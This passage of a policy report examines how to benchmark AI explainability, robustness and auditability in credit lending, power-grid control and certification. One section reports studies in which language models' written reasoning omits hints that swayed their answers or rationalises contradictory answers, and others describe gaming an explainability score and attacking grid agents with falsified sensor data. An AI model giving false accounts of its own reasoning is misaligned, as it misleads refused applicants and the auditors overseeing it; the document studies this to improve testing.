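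OpenXAI, an academic benchmark for explanation methods that Chirag Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, combines data sets, including several on credit, with 22 measures of faithfulness, stability and fairness. Some of these measures compare an explanation with the weights inside a simple model, treating the weights as the right answer. In the lender's example the weights are 2 and 3, so card use would always rank first. An explanation that named the missed payment would score lower, although US law allows lenders to give it.

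### When a language model states its own reasons

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that bankers can now ask a language model to draft a credit memo. The model will also give reasons for a recommendation in fluent prose, without SHAP or LIME, but these may not be the reasons that produced the recommendation.

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers can introduce an influence themselves. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and its written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

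In another 2025 test, which used no hints, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave plausible arguments each time. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

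These two tests give very different impressions of the same Claude model. The first counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, while the second looks for a particular kind of contradiction across many ordinary questions. The models are all old now, so the tests' designs matter more than their percentages. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR found that models nearly always revealed how they had used a hint when using it required complicated reasoning. That is less reassuring for lenders, because a surname or postcode can influence a decision without complicated reasoning.

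A credit benchmark could use the same approach, with testers submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the surname. They would find the pairs in which the recommendation changes and count how often the model's explanation mentions the name. If the explanation gives income as the reason instead, it is false, and a lender that copies it into a letter to the applicant could break US law.

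Repeating the question is an easier check. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a method that groups a model's repeated answers by meaning and calculates how widely they spread. Suppose a model explains the same refusal ten times, and cites debt seven times, income twice and job tenure once. The spread, measured as entropy, is about 73% of the maximum for three groups, which is a warning sign. But the method cannot catch a model that gives the same false reason every time.

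Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of language models and found no shared measures of accountability. Technical researchers measured errors and bias, while researchers who wrote about governance did not measure human oversight or people's chances of getting a bad decision corrected.

### How supervisors manage without a benchmark

Bank supervisors have dealt with unreliable models for decades, mostly by checking how banks manage them. From 2011 the main US guidance was SR 11-7, under which banks tested and documented their models and had independent experts challenge them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, replaced it on 17 April 2026. US bank regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management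 Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main ideas of SR 11-7. To check whether a model's design is sound, a bank may use "interpretability measures" or benchmark the model, which here means comparing it with alternatives rather than entering it in a shared test. Banks also set their own limits for acceptable performance.

The guidance is optional. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so quickly. A bank that uses a language model to write refusal letters must still obey Regulation B, but the guidance does not cover how to test the reasons given in those letters.

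This flexibility has some merit, because a single explainability score could push banks towards whatever is easiest to measure. But the flexibility also leaves supervisors with files they cannot easily compare.

*Managing explanations*, a September 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors worldwide, warns that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors accept less explainable models if these perform better and banks add suitable safeguards. Where banks use models to calculate how much capital they need, supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of loans or set a floor on the capital figure. A floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody can explain it, but it does not help applicants who are refused credit.

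In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed broader guidelines that would cover all financial institutions and include generative AI and agents. Firms would list the AI they use and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then apply controls, including on explainability, in proportion to the risk, but the proposal did not set a common score.

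### TRACE and the problem of gaming

In October 2026 an independent researcher offered a number that could fill this gap. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes to score the explanation of each decision as

*Q* = 0.5*C* + 0.3*A* + 0.2*S*

*C* measures how much of the prediction the eight most important SHAP factors account for. *A* is the agreement between SHAP and LIME, measured by Kendall's τ, and *S* is the stability of explanations for similar decisions over time. A decision counts as poorly explained if *Q* is below 0.75. Each week the firm checks a sample of 500 decisions and reports the share that are poorly explained, which Pathak calls the explainability debt score.

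In a case study of a fraud detector that processed 50,000 transactions a day, this share rose from 11% at launch to 23% a year later, although accuracy stayed the same. Among transactions above $10,000, it was 62%. If these results hold elsewhere, supervisors should ask lenders to monitor their explanations as well as their error rates.

The details are less convincing. Pathak reports that the score rose by 0.008 a week, and that this trend predicted six months ahead that the score would cross a limit of 0.25 around the time of an audit. But the published scores rose by only about 0.0024 a week, and the score on audit day was 0.23, below the limit. The legal argument is also weak. Pathak presents the score as a way to comply with the AI Act's transparency rules, but gives the wrong start date for them (August 2026) and applies them to fraud detection, which they do not cover.

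The formula can also pass an explanation when SHAP and LIME seriously disagree. If coverage and stability are perfect but the two methods disagree on the order of four out of ten pairs of factors, agreement is 0.2 and *Q* is 0.5 + 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.76, which is a pass. Pathak describes low agreement as a failure however confident the explanation is, and mentions a separate minimum of 0.7, but the formula does not enforce that minimum.

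Pathak asks whether an organisation can optimise its explainability debt score (EDS) "without improving actual governance". It almost certainly can, for example by lowering the pass mark or choosing two explanation methods that tend to agree. A model built to deceive SHAP and LIME, like the one in Slack's experiment, could score well on all three parts of the formula because none of them directly tests faithfulness.

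A supervisor could make cheating harder by fixing the methods, the reference group and the pass mark, and by testing faithfulness on applications the lender has not seen. It would still need evidence that a better score means better explanations. Pathak suggests collecting scores and audit outcomes from many organisations to decide what the pass mark should be. That would be more useful than adopting 0.75 based on one case study. Pathak also wants TRACE to become an industry standard, but has applied for a patent on parts of it, so a standards body would need to settle the licensing terms first.

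### Which international body could adopt a common measure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the most plausible body to set common tests for bank models. It sets global rules on how much capital banks must hold, and its members commit to putting them into national law. It has also used a shared numerical test since 1996. Banks use models to estimate a trading loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors then count the days on which the actual loss was larger, over 250 trading days. Up to four such days puts a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone, which normally means that the bank must hold more capital.

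This test works because everyone can see the losses. The committee could set a similar test for the robustness of credit models, since banks eventually learn who repaid. A test for explainability would be much harder to set because there is no observed outcome to count. The committee could still require banks to report the explanation method, the reference group and the result of a fixed faithfulness test, so that supervisors could compare results between banks that use the same method and reference group.

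However, refusal letters are mainly a consumer protection issue, while the committee is mainly concerned with whether banks stay solvent. Many lenders aren't banks. A common test of the letters would therefore also need support from consumer regulators such as the CFPB.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, has a wider remit but is less suited to writing a test. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities can monitor the use of AI in finance. The Board could encourage authorities to collect the same information about explanations, but its recommendations are not legally binding.

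The International Association of Insurance Supervisors could adapt the methods for insurers, which also have to justify refusals and prices. It published a paper on supervising AI in July 2025, but papers of this type explain how to apply existing principles and do not add requirements, so a common measure for insurance would have to go into the association's standards. Insurers would also need their own data and reference groups, because a factor that predicts missed loan payments may not predict a car accident.

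## Energy: testing AI that helps run a power grid

Energy is the easiest of the three sectors in which to build a shared robustness test, because engineers can use a simulator to calculate what happens to a power grid when a line fails. Banks, by comparison, can never observe the correct explanation for a refusal. Long before AI, grid operators tested robustness with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after it loses any single component. This rule tests the grid itself but does not cover the software that advises its operators.

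### What a grid operator does

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must produce as much as customers use from one second to the next. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, while control room staff watch for lines that carry too much power. If a line stays overloaded for too long, protective equipment disconnects it. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and the cascade can end in a blackout.

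*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how an AI assistant would fit into a grid dispatcher's work. The dispatcher checks the network every five minutes and tries to spot problems a few hours ahead. The assistant recommends a remedy and gives its expected effect and a level of confidence. The dispatcher can accept the remedy, ask for an explanation or look for something else. Most remedies involve either switching equipment to reroute power, which costs little, or paying some power stations to produce more and others less.

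The N-1 rule requires grid operators to act before anything has gone wrong. Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, bring 120 megawatts into a city. Each carries 60, so neither is overloaded, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 120. The operator must therefore cut the flow to 100 megawatts, perhaps by running a more expensive power station inside the city. With a third identical line, the operator could bring in 200 megawatts under the N-1 rule, but only 100 if the supply had to survive any two failures.

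Unlike the AI Act, the N-1 rule sets a specific test. If any one component of the grid fails, flows and voltages must stay within their limits, and a single overload is enough to fail. Grid operators in Europe and North America must follow versions of this rule.

Going further quickly becomes expensive, because the number of pairs among *n* lines is

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

A grid with 100 lines has 100 possible single outages, but 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. If each simulation takes a tenth of a second, one computer needs ten seconds for the single outages, about eight minutes for the pairs and four and a half hours for the groups of three. With 10,000 lines, the pairs alone would take 58 days. Operators can use many computers at once. Most pairs of lines are also too far apart to matter, so operators concentrate on likely combinations, such as two lines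 on the same pylons.

Checking for outages is harder with an AI controller because it has to compare many possible actions. Checking 1,000 actions against 100 outages would take 100,000 simulations for one decision. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) therefore proposes training the controller in advance against an opponent, a second program that disconnects lines at bad moments.

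### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, used this idea in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 round, which attracted more than 300 participants. They competed on Grid2Op, free software that simulates a week of grid operation in 2,016 steps of five minutes. At each step, an AI agent receives the state of the whole network and chooses an action, and a physical simulator calculates the result. The simulation ends early if any customers lose power.

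Agents could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and could also change the output of power stations. As in a real control room, they could not keep switching the same equipment, and had to wait a few hours before reconnecting a failed line. They could simulate an action before taking it, but could not see future demand or failures.

The competition had two tracks. On the robustness track, an opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The adaptability track tested distribution shift. Agents trained on grids with 10% to 30% renewable energy, then had to run grids with a mix they did not know.

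An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than a program that never acts, and 80 for completing the week. It could earn the last 20 points by also cutting operating costs. The final score was the average over 24 hidden weeks.

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59 points for robustness and 51 for adaptability. The organisers' rule-based program scored about 25 on the robustness track. But the runner-up on adaptability scored 49 with a simple program that simulated 200 switching actions and picked the best, so machine learning added little on that track. The ten best agents on each track all simulated actions before choosing one, including those that used trained neural networks.

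Nine weeks on the robustness track went unfinished, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high. On the adaptability track, agents struggled with the highest shares of renewable energy. No team earned any of the 20 points for lower costs.

These scores are useful for comparing agents but not for deciding whether to use one. An agent that completed 18 weeks and scored zero in the other six would average 60, about the same as the winner. That is impressive when an opponent is cutting lines, but the same failure rate on a real country's grid would mean roughly one blackout a month. The scale is also uneven, since failing a few steps earlier could lower an agent's score for a week by up to 20 points.

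*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes the next round, in which agents could warn a human operator when they had little confidence in their own actions. Each warning used up part of a limited attention budget, so agents could not warn all the time. The warnings are a good addition because a dispatcher needs to know when to stop relying on the software.

The 2021 opponent attacked every agent at the same times, but not always on the same lines. It was more likely to attack heavily loaded lines, and each agent's earlier decisions affected which lines those were. The attacks were realistic, but two agents could face different tests in the same simulated week.

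### What the simulator leaves out

Later work has made the tests stricter without making them much larger. *RL2Grid* (2025) adds safety constraints to Grid2Op, so that an agent incurs a penalty each time it overloads a line, even if no blackout follows. This is closer to how operators judge safety. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) still uses the 59-line grid from the 2021 competition and stops each run after 200 five-minute steps, which is less than 17 hours of simulated time.

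Grid2Op calculates a stable state of the grid for each time step, usually five minutes long, and does not simulate what happens between steps. In April 2025, a cascade of excessive voltages blacked out Spain and Portugal, and the final collapse took well under five minutes. Good performance in Grid2Op therefore does not show that an agent could prevent such a collapse.

The competition grids were also synthetic, and agents received complete and correct data. Operators usually keep detailed models of their own grids confidential because an attacker could use them, so sharing the simulator is not enough for a realistic test. If each operator ran the test on its own grid, the scores would depend partly on how strong that grid was.

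### AI4REALNET: robustness to bad data

AI4REALNET, a project with EU and Swiss funding, extends this work to railways and air traffic control. It runs until March 2027, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios by September 2025. The three fields share a framework, but each has its own simulator.

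In the robustness track of the 2020 competition, the opponent damaged the grid. Tjhay and colleagues, who worked on AI4REALNET, instead left the grid intact and falsified the data the agent received. An ordinary N-1 check does not cover this because it tests for the failure of a component, not for false data about an intact grid.

Tjhay and colleagues tried three kinds of disturbance on an agent running a small test grid with 14 connection points. The first introduced random errors, such as a sensor reading of zero, that lasted half an hour on average. The second altered readings by up to 10%, in whichever direction would most weaken the agent's preferred action. They chose 10% because earlier research suggested that control-room software cannot detect smaller changes. The third came from an attacker that had learned when and where to interfere.

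| Disturbance | Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | Performance compared with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 20% chance of a new one at each step | 6 | Grid survived about 95% as long |
| Calculated changes of up to 10% | 2 | Survival time and total reward above 90% |
| Trained attacker | 53 | Survival time and total reward below 30% |

A supplier that tested this agent only against random errors could have called it robust. The trained attacker exposed a serious weakness in the agent, but it could also replace readings with zeros or very large numbers, which a control room's error checks might catch. The weakness may therefore be smaller in a control room that checks its data first.

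Some measures can also mislead on their own. With the calculated changes, the agent's reward per action rose above 120% of its normal level, so a buyer who saw only that figure might think the false data had improved the agent.

Tjhay and colleagues also measured how long the agent took to recover. In one example, its performance declined for about 190 steps and took another 110 to recover. At five minutes a step, that is about 16 hours of decline and nine of recovery. A dispatcher would probably have taken over long before the agent recovered.

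They relate their measures to two properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2: whether outputs stay stable and whether a system can reach a dangerous state. But they tested a sample of 35 runs, while the standard describes how to prove such properties. They left the thresholds for later work with the people who make decisions in control rooms.

AI4REALNET's plans for explainability are less precise. CORDIS describes "what-if" displays and protocols for measuring trust, workload and user experience. Measuring trust has the same weakness as measuring doctors' satisfaction with explanations, so a stricter test would count how many harmful recommendations dispatchers reject before the grid overloads. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned validation campaigns, which could include such a test.

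### Language models as power engineers

Researchers have also begun to test whether language models can do the calculations behind grid decisions. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides 121 expert-checked cases in which a model must turn a written request into a program that finds the best way to run a grid. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) introduces PowerCodeBench, a set of 2,000 coding tasks on 39 networks. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents find information and reason about power systems.

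*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the N-1 rule. It used a small grid with 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible double outages. Each agent could simulate only 80 of these and had to report the 20 most dangerous. A hidden program simulated all 1,035 and checked the answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found and reported an average of 30% of the 20 worst pairs, compared with 8% for random choice and 52% for a simple rule that picked the most heavily loaded lines. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so GPT-5.5's score is out of date, but the comparison is still useful because 30% might have looked like a success without the simple rule. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer, although they had a tool for adjusting power stations.

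The scoring also covers part of auditability. An agent earns full credit for a dangerous pair only if the log shows that it simulated the pair before reporting it. One model, Command-R, simulated 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report, so it received credit for only 2%. An engineer could use the same logs to check why an agent called a grid safe.

The benchmark's "false-safe rate" also needs correction. It is the share of dangerous pairs missing from an agent's supported report. The test counts 52 pairs as dangerous but allows agents to report only 20, so even a perfect agent would miss 32 and have a false-safe rate of 62%. The organisers should allow longer reports or define fewer pairs as dangerous. The trial also did not cover voltage problems, so even the best score would not show that a grid was secure.

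*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 41 kinds of task, such as setting protective relays and restoring power after a fault. The strongest agents all scored 97% or more, so the benchmark is better for comparing weaker systems. GLM-4.6 scored 78% with one set of supporting software and 44% with another, so benchmark results need to describe the whole system, not just name the model.

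Data rules often prevent grid operators from sending network details to a model on someone else's computers, so they may have to use smaller models that they can run themselves. They could learn little about how well these smaller models perform from a high score for the best commercial model.

Trashchenkov's benchmark also keeps its questions secret with little effort. A program creates new cases from a private number, so anyone can inspect the program without learning the cases. The organisers of the malaria test did not have this option. In a check of the program, all 328 new cases had valid solutions.

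But the answers used for scoring also come from software, which can be wrong. In one case, three agents all correctly located the faulty section of a network, but an error in the scoring program caused it to mark them wrong. The program's own checks had missed the error because the reference solution used the same code. A shared grid benchmark should therefore use at least two independently written programs to calculate the answers.

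### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

In April 2026, NIST announced a profile that would apply its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names energy, water and transport among the sectors it will cover. The concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, lists four "stringent requirements" in critical infrastructure: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. It does not define them or say how to test them, but each could become part of a grid benchmark:

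| Requirement | Possible test on a grid | What someone would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic behaviour | Submit the same grid state 100 times and compare the recommendations | Whether two equally safe recommendations count as different |
| Explainability | Mix in harmful recommendations and count how many dispatchers reject in time | How many they must reject |
| Graceful degradation | Remove sensor readings one by one and track the quality of the advice | How much worse it may get with each missing reading |
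| Fail-safe operation | Cut off the software in the middle of a task | What state the grid should be in afterwards |

A deterministic system is easier to audit because an investigator can reproduce its advice after a blackout. The advice may still be wrong, however, and the system may respond very differently to two almost identical grid states, so testers would need to check robustness separately.

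Fail-safe operation is harder to define for a grid than for a train, because a train can usually stop but a grid has to keep supplying power. Disconnecting a line for safety can overload the others. The safest response to a software failure may be to keep the last settings and hand control to a dispatcher, but this works only if the dispatcher has had enough practice.

The note also calls for resistance to attacks at every stage of a system's life and for rigorous testing. Its examples include monitoring systems that detect when conditions move outside the range engineers have verified. Such monitoring would have been useful on the adaptability track, where agents struggled on grids with a lot of renewable energy.

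Most of the profile remains to be written, and NIST did not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. NIST asked for examples of how operators use AI, existing rules that the profile should fit, and gaps in current guidance. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and informal online discussions.

NIST did publish two related drafts. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) covers the computers that control physical equipment, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) classifies attacks on AI systems. The second could help a benchmark's organisers choose which attacks to include. Neither draft replaces the profile, which is supposed to help operators tell their suppliers what they need.

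### Carnegie's case for acting sooner

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published a broader set of proposals on 3 December. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that companies are adopting AI in critical infrastructure faster than anyone is managing the risks. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle to contain.

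NIST's profile would mainly guide operators and their suppliers. Pendleton and colleagues also address governments, and want infrastructure made more resilient before AI is so deeply embedded that changes become too expensive. They point out that AI and the grid depend on each other, since AI helps run the grid and needs its electricity. They also expect AI to replace some workers, leaving fewer people who could step in when it fails.

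A benchmark that tests one product at a time would miss part of this problem. If ten grid operators use the same AI service, one faulty update could affect them all at once. The N-1 rule requires a grid to withstand the loss of any one component, and operators could count the shared service as a component. They would then have to show that their grids stay within safe limits both when the service stops working everywhere and when it gives every operator the same bad advice.

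### Which energy bodies could adopt a test

Three kinds of organisation could turn this research into a shared benchmark for AI in control rooms, but as of December 2026 none appears to require or endorse one.

The IEC works with ISO on AI and also has committees on power systems. One of them, TC 57, maintains a common format that operators use to describe their networks to each other. The committee could extend this format to cover test grids, outages and false sensor readings, so that a supplier could run the same test in France and Japan. Using the extended format would be voluntary.

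The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that US regulators can enforce with fines, and it already requires control-room operators to pass an exam. It could naturally extend this to testing the software that advises them. NERC could begin by requiring operators to record the software's advice and what the dispatcher did with it, which they could do before anyone agreed on a pass mark.

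Europe's transmission operators work together through an association called ENTSO-E. Two of its members, RTE and the Dutch-German operator TenneT, had staff on the team that wrote up the 2020 competition, so the association could draw on their experience. It could also build realistic test grids from members' data without revealing the details of any one country's network. Any requirement to use the test would have to come from EU lawmakers or national regulators, and the AI Act's duties would apply only to software that counts as a safety component.

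Someone would also have to maintain the test after AI4REALNET's funding ends in March 2027. In February 2026, the project presented its software to LF Energy, a foundation that supports open-source projects for the energy industry (AI4REALNET, 2026). LF Energy could maintain the public code, while ENTSO-E or a testing laboratory kept the secret cases. The operators would still have to agree on thresholds. A good starting point, based on N-1, is that software should never recommend an action that leaves the grid unable to survive the next failure if a safe alternative exists.

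## Certification and audit: can auditability be measured?

A simulator can test grid software, but it cannot show whether the supplier keeps proper records or corrects the faults it finds. Buyers who want to know this often ask for a certificate. The best-known international certificate for AI covers the requirements of the standard *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, which organisations of any size or sector can use.

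### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The certificate applies to an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes it uses to develop, provide or use AI. A company has to show, for example, that it assesses the risks of its systems, puts someone in charge of them and corrects mistakes. An annex lists 38 specific safeguards, called controls, including some for event logs and the origin of data. Companies can leave out controls that don't apply if they give reasons, so two certified companies may have passed different checks.

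Like the EU's quality management standard, the certificate does not cover how well a particular model works. One certified company's tuberculosis detector could miss 5% of cases and another's 15%. A certificate may also cover only part of a company, so a hospital should check that it covers the team that built the product.

Auditors have time to examine only a sample of a company's work. If 4 of its 40 models have incomplete logs and the auditors pick 4 models at random, they have a 36% chance of picking at least one faulty model. They normally return every year, which improves the odds, but a certificate is still weak evidence about any single product.

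Product certification could fill this gap. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, explains that a scheme for certifying AI products can use an existing management certificate to avoid repeating tests. In such a scheme, the certifier could rely on the management certificate for the company's procedures and spend its own time running a shared benchmark.

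### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 mainly sets rules for the companies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of management systems in general.

Clients usually choose and pay their certifier, which gives it a reason to be lenient. In the final draft, ISO/IEC therefore barred certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if they call the work an "inspection". They can still teach public courses if they give only general information.

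Audit teams need to know both the AI technique and the industry where it is used, such as image recognition in healthcare. Few people have all the required skills, so the team's members can cover them between them. Certifiers estimate how long an audit should take from the number of people involved in the client's AI work, then adjust the estimate. This should make it harder for certifiers to win customers by offering very short audits. But headcount is a poor guide to risk, since ten engineers can build a credit model that assesses millions of people.

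For a certificate from Japan to be accepted in Germany, someone has to vouch for the Japanese certifier. Most countries have an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, that checks certifiers and watches them carry out audits. Accreditation bodies from other countries then assess that body. Bodies that pass can join a recognition arrangement, long run by the International Accreditation Forum, whose members agree to treat one another's accredited certificates as equally reliable. ISO/IEC wrote 42006 for both accreditation bodies and their foreign assessors, so both use the same minimum requirements for certifiers' competence.

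Recognition covers only particular types of certification, so a buyer should check that it extends to AI management systems in both countries. Companies can also buy certificates from unaccredited certifiers. Regulators do not have to accept even an accredited certificate as proof that a product is legal. Under the EU AI Act, for example, they do not have to accept ISO/IEC 42001 certification as such proof.

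### What an auditability score could count

A certificate gives a yes or no answer about an organisation. A measure of auditability would instead let buyers compare individual systems. It could have five components:

| Component | Possible score | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Share of decisions with every required entry | The log may omit whole decisions |
| Traceable data and model versions | Share of decisions that an auditor can link to the exact model and data | The link may lead to a file that nobody kept |
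| Repeatable results | Share of old cases that give the same output again | A model can repeat its mistakes perfectly |
| Depth of access | Share of items on a fixed list that the auditor could inspect | The access may come too late to be useful |
| Time to reconstruct a decision | Median and longest time for a random sample | Staff may prepare if they know which cases are coming |

The first score depends heavily on whether testers count entries or decisions. Suppose a bank has to make five entries for each loan application, and each entry is present 98% of the time. If the gaps are unrelated, only about 90% of applications have all five. The auditor should also choose the applications from a source other than the log, such as the bank's post room or payment system, because a sample drawn from the log cannot include decisions that the bank never logged.

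A timed reconstruction is probably the best single test because it requires most of the other components. An auditor could pick 20 refused applications and ask the bank to show which model version assessed each one, on what data and with what result. If 19 take less than an hour and one takes nine days because the engineer who knew the system has left, the longest time will reveal the problem but the median will not.

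Even a perfect reconstruction of a model's outputs may not be enough for an audit. If a hospital does not record patients' sex, an auditor can rerun the model on every scan and still not find out whether it misses more disease in women. Anyone scoring auditability therefore has to specify the criteria that the auditor wants to check.

No published standard or index appears to score all five components. The closest standard for logs is ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out capabilities, requirements and a common structure for information about events. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026, and ISO/IEC later produced a final draft. It could help with the AI Act's logging duty, which does not specify most of what logs must contain. The standard's stated scope does not include a score for completeness,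 but testers could use its requirements to decide which entries to count.

Other work covers only one component of auditability or measures something related. The grid benchmark PowerAgentBench-SS checks whether an AI agent's log supports its report, but only for one task. Stanford researchers' Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they disclose, but a company can disclose a lot and still be unable to reconstruct a decision. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels from AVERI, a US institute that promotes audits of the most advanced AI. These levels indicate how much confidence an audit can provide, which depends partly on the auditor's access. They do not measure how well a hospital or bank keeps its records.

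### What stands in the way of audits

Verma and colleagues divide the obstacles to AI audits into technical, organisational, methodological and regulatory ones. The technical obstacles include the difficulty of understanding large models and the possibility that systems that learn while in use will change after the audit. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began to post racist messages within 24 hours of its release in 2016, after hostile users had taught it to, so an audit of its training data the day before release could not have found them.

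Organisational obstacles may be easier to remove, but developers often see documentation as slow and optional. In 2019 Buenos Aires connected its street cameras to a facial recognition system without adequate logs or accuracy records. A lawsuit later revealed that police had searched for nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives, and the system had led to at least 140 wrongful stops or arrests. Better logs might have exposed this without a court case.

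Audit methods are another weak point. A 2024 interview study of 35 auditors by Ojewale and colleagues, cited by Verma and colleagues, suggested that the many available audit tools still do too little to hold companies accountable. Audit frameworks also differ in scope and metrics, so two audits of the same system may not cover the same things.

Laws add to the confusion because they rely on general principles that can conflict, such as openness and intellectual property protection. Auditors also lack protection from lawsuits. Verma and colleagues are less reliable on legal details. They say the US Algorithmic Accountability Act was enacted under President Biden, but Congress did not pass it.

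Their examples also suggest that auditors need different access for different questions. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that IBM's facial analysis system misidentified the gender of about 35% of dark-skinned women and 1% of light-skinned men. They needed only to submit photographs and count the errors. By contrast, auditors needed internal data to find that the Dutch student finance agency's fraud checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. Anyone could have understood the agency's simple three-factor rule, but the rule alone didn't show whom it affected. The government announced €61 million in compensation.

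### Forty-four requirements for a robustness audit

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) set out what any method for auditing robustness should include. They selected 74 of 2,890 publications, extracted 43 requirements from them, and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate each requirement. Respondents agreed with the requirement in about 81% of the 5,504 ratings, and the team classed 41 requirements as strongly supported.

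Several requirements match the components of an auditability score. Organisations should log inputs, outputs, errors and updates where auditors need them to diagnose failures, and record where data came from and how it was processed. They should also specify in advance what access auditors will have. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers code, documents and internal test results. Other requirements cover independent auditors, a precise statement of what the system must withstand, and new checks when the model, data or conditions change.

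The 44th requirement came from two survey comments and covers the outside models, data and services a system depends on. Auditors would have to state how limited access to these restricts their conclusions. This is particularly useful for hospitals and banks that build on another company's language model, because they cannot give an auditor access they don't have themselves.

The high approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Few people would object to a statement such as "data should be checked for errors", and only about 8% of those invited to the survey responded. Nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits, as Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge. Some requirements also conflict, since audits should use standard metrics so that results are comparable but also adapt tests and thresholds to each industry. The list is a good starting point for a checklist, but counting the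 requirements met would not produce a meaningful score, because a missing log would count the same as an awkward dashboard.

### Would two auditors agree?

An auditability score is of little use if it depends on who carries out the audit. Suppose two auditors independently examine the same company and each passes 40 of its 50 controls:

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
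| **Auditor A passes** | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| **Auditor A fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 40 | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 40 controls, or 80%. But because both pass most controls, they would often agree even if they decided at random. The chance that both pass a control is 0.8 × 0.8, and the chance that both fail it is 0.2 × 0.2, which gives 68% in total. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

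κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the 15 controls that at least one auditor failed, both failed only 5. The company would therefore get the same overall mark from either auditor but a largely different list of problems to fix.

Fifty controls are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the verdicts are independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.06 to 0.69. When failures are rare, kappa can also be low despite high agreement. If each auditor fails just one control, and it is a different one, they agree on 96% of controls but kappa is slightly below zero. A trial should therefore include many defects.

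The organisers could prepare a set of records with known faults, such as missing logs and a mislabelled model version, and give it to ten audit teams. They could then check which controls the teams judge consistently and whether those judgements are correct, since teams can agree and still be wrong. They could also include staff interviews, since auditors who agree on documents may ask staff different questions.

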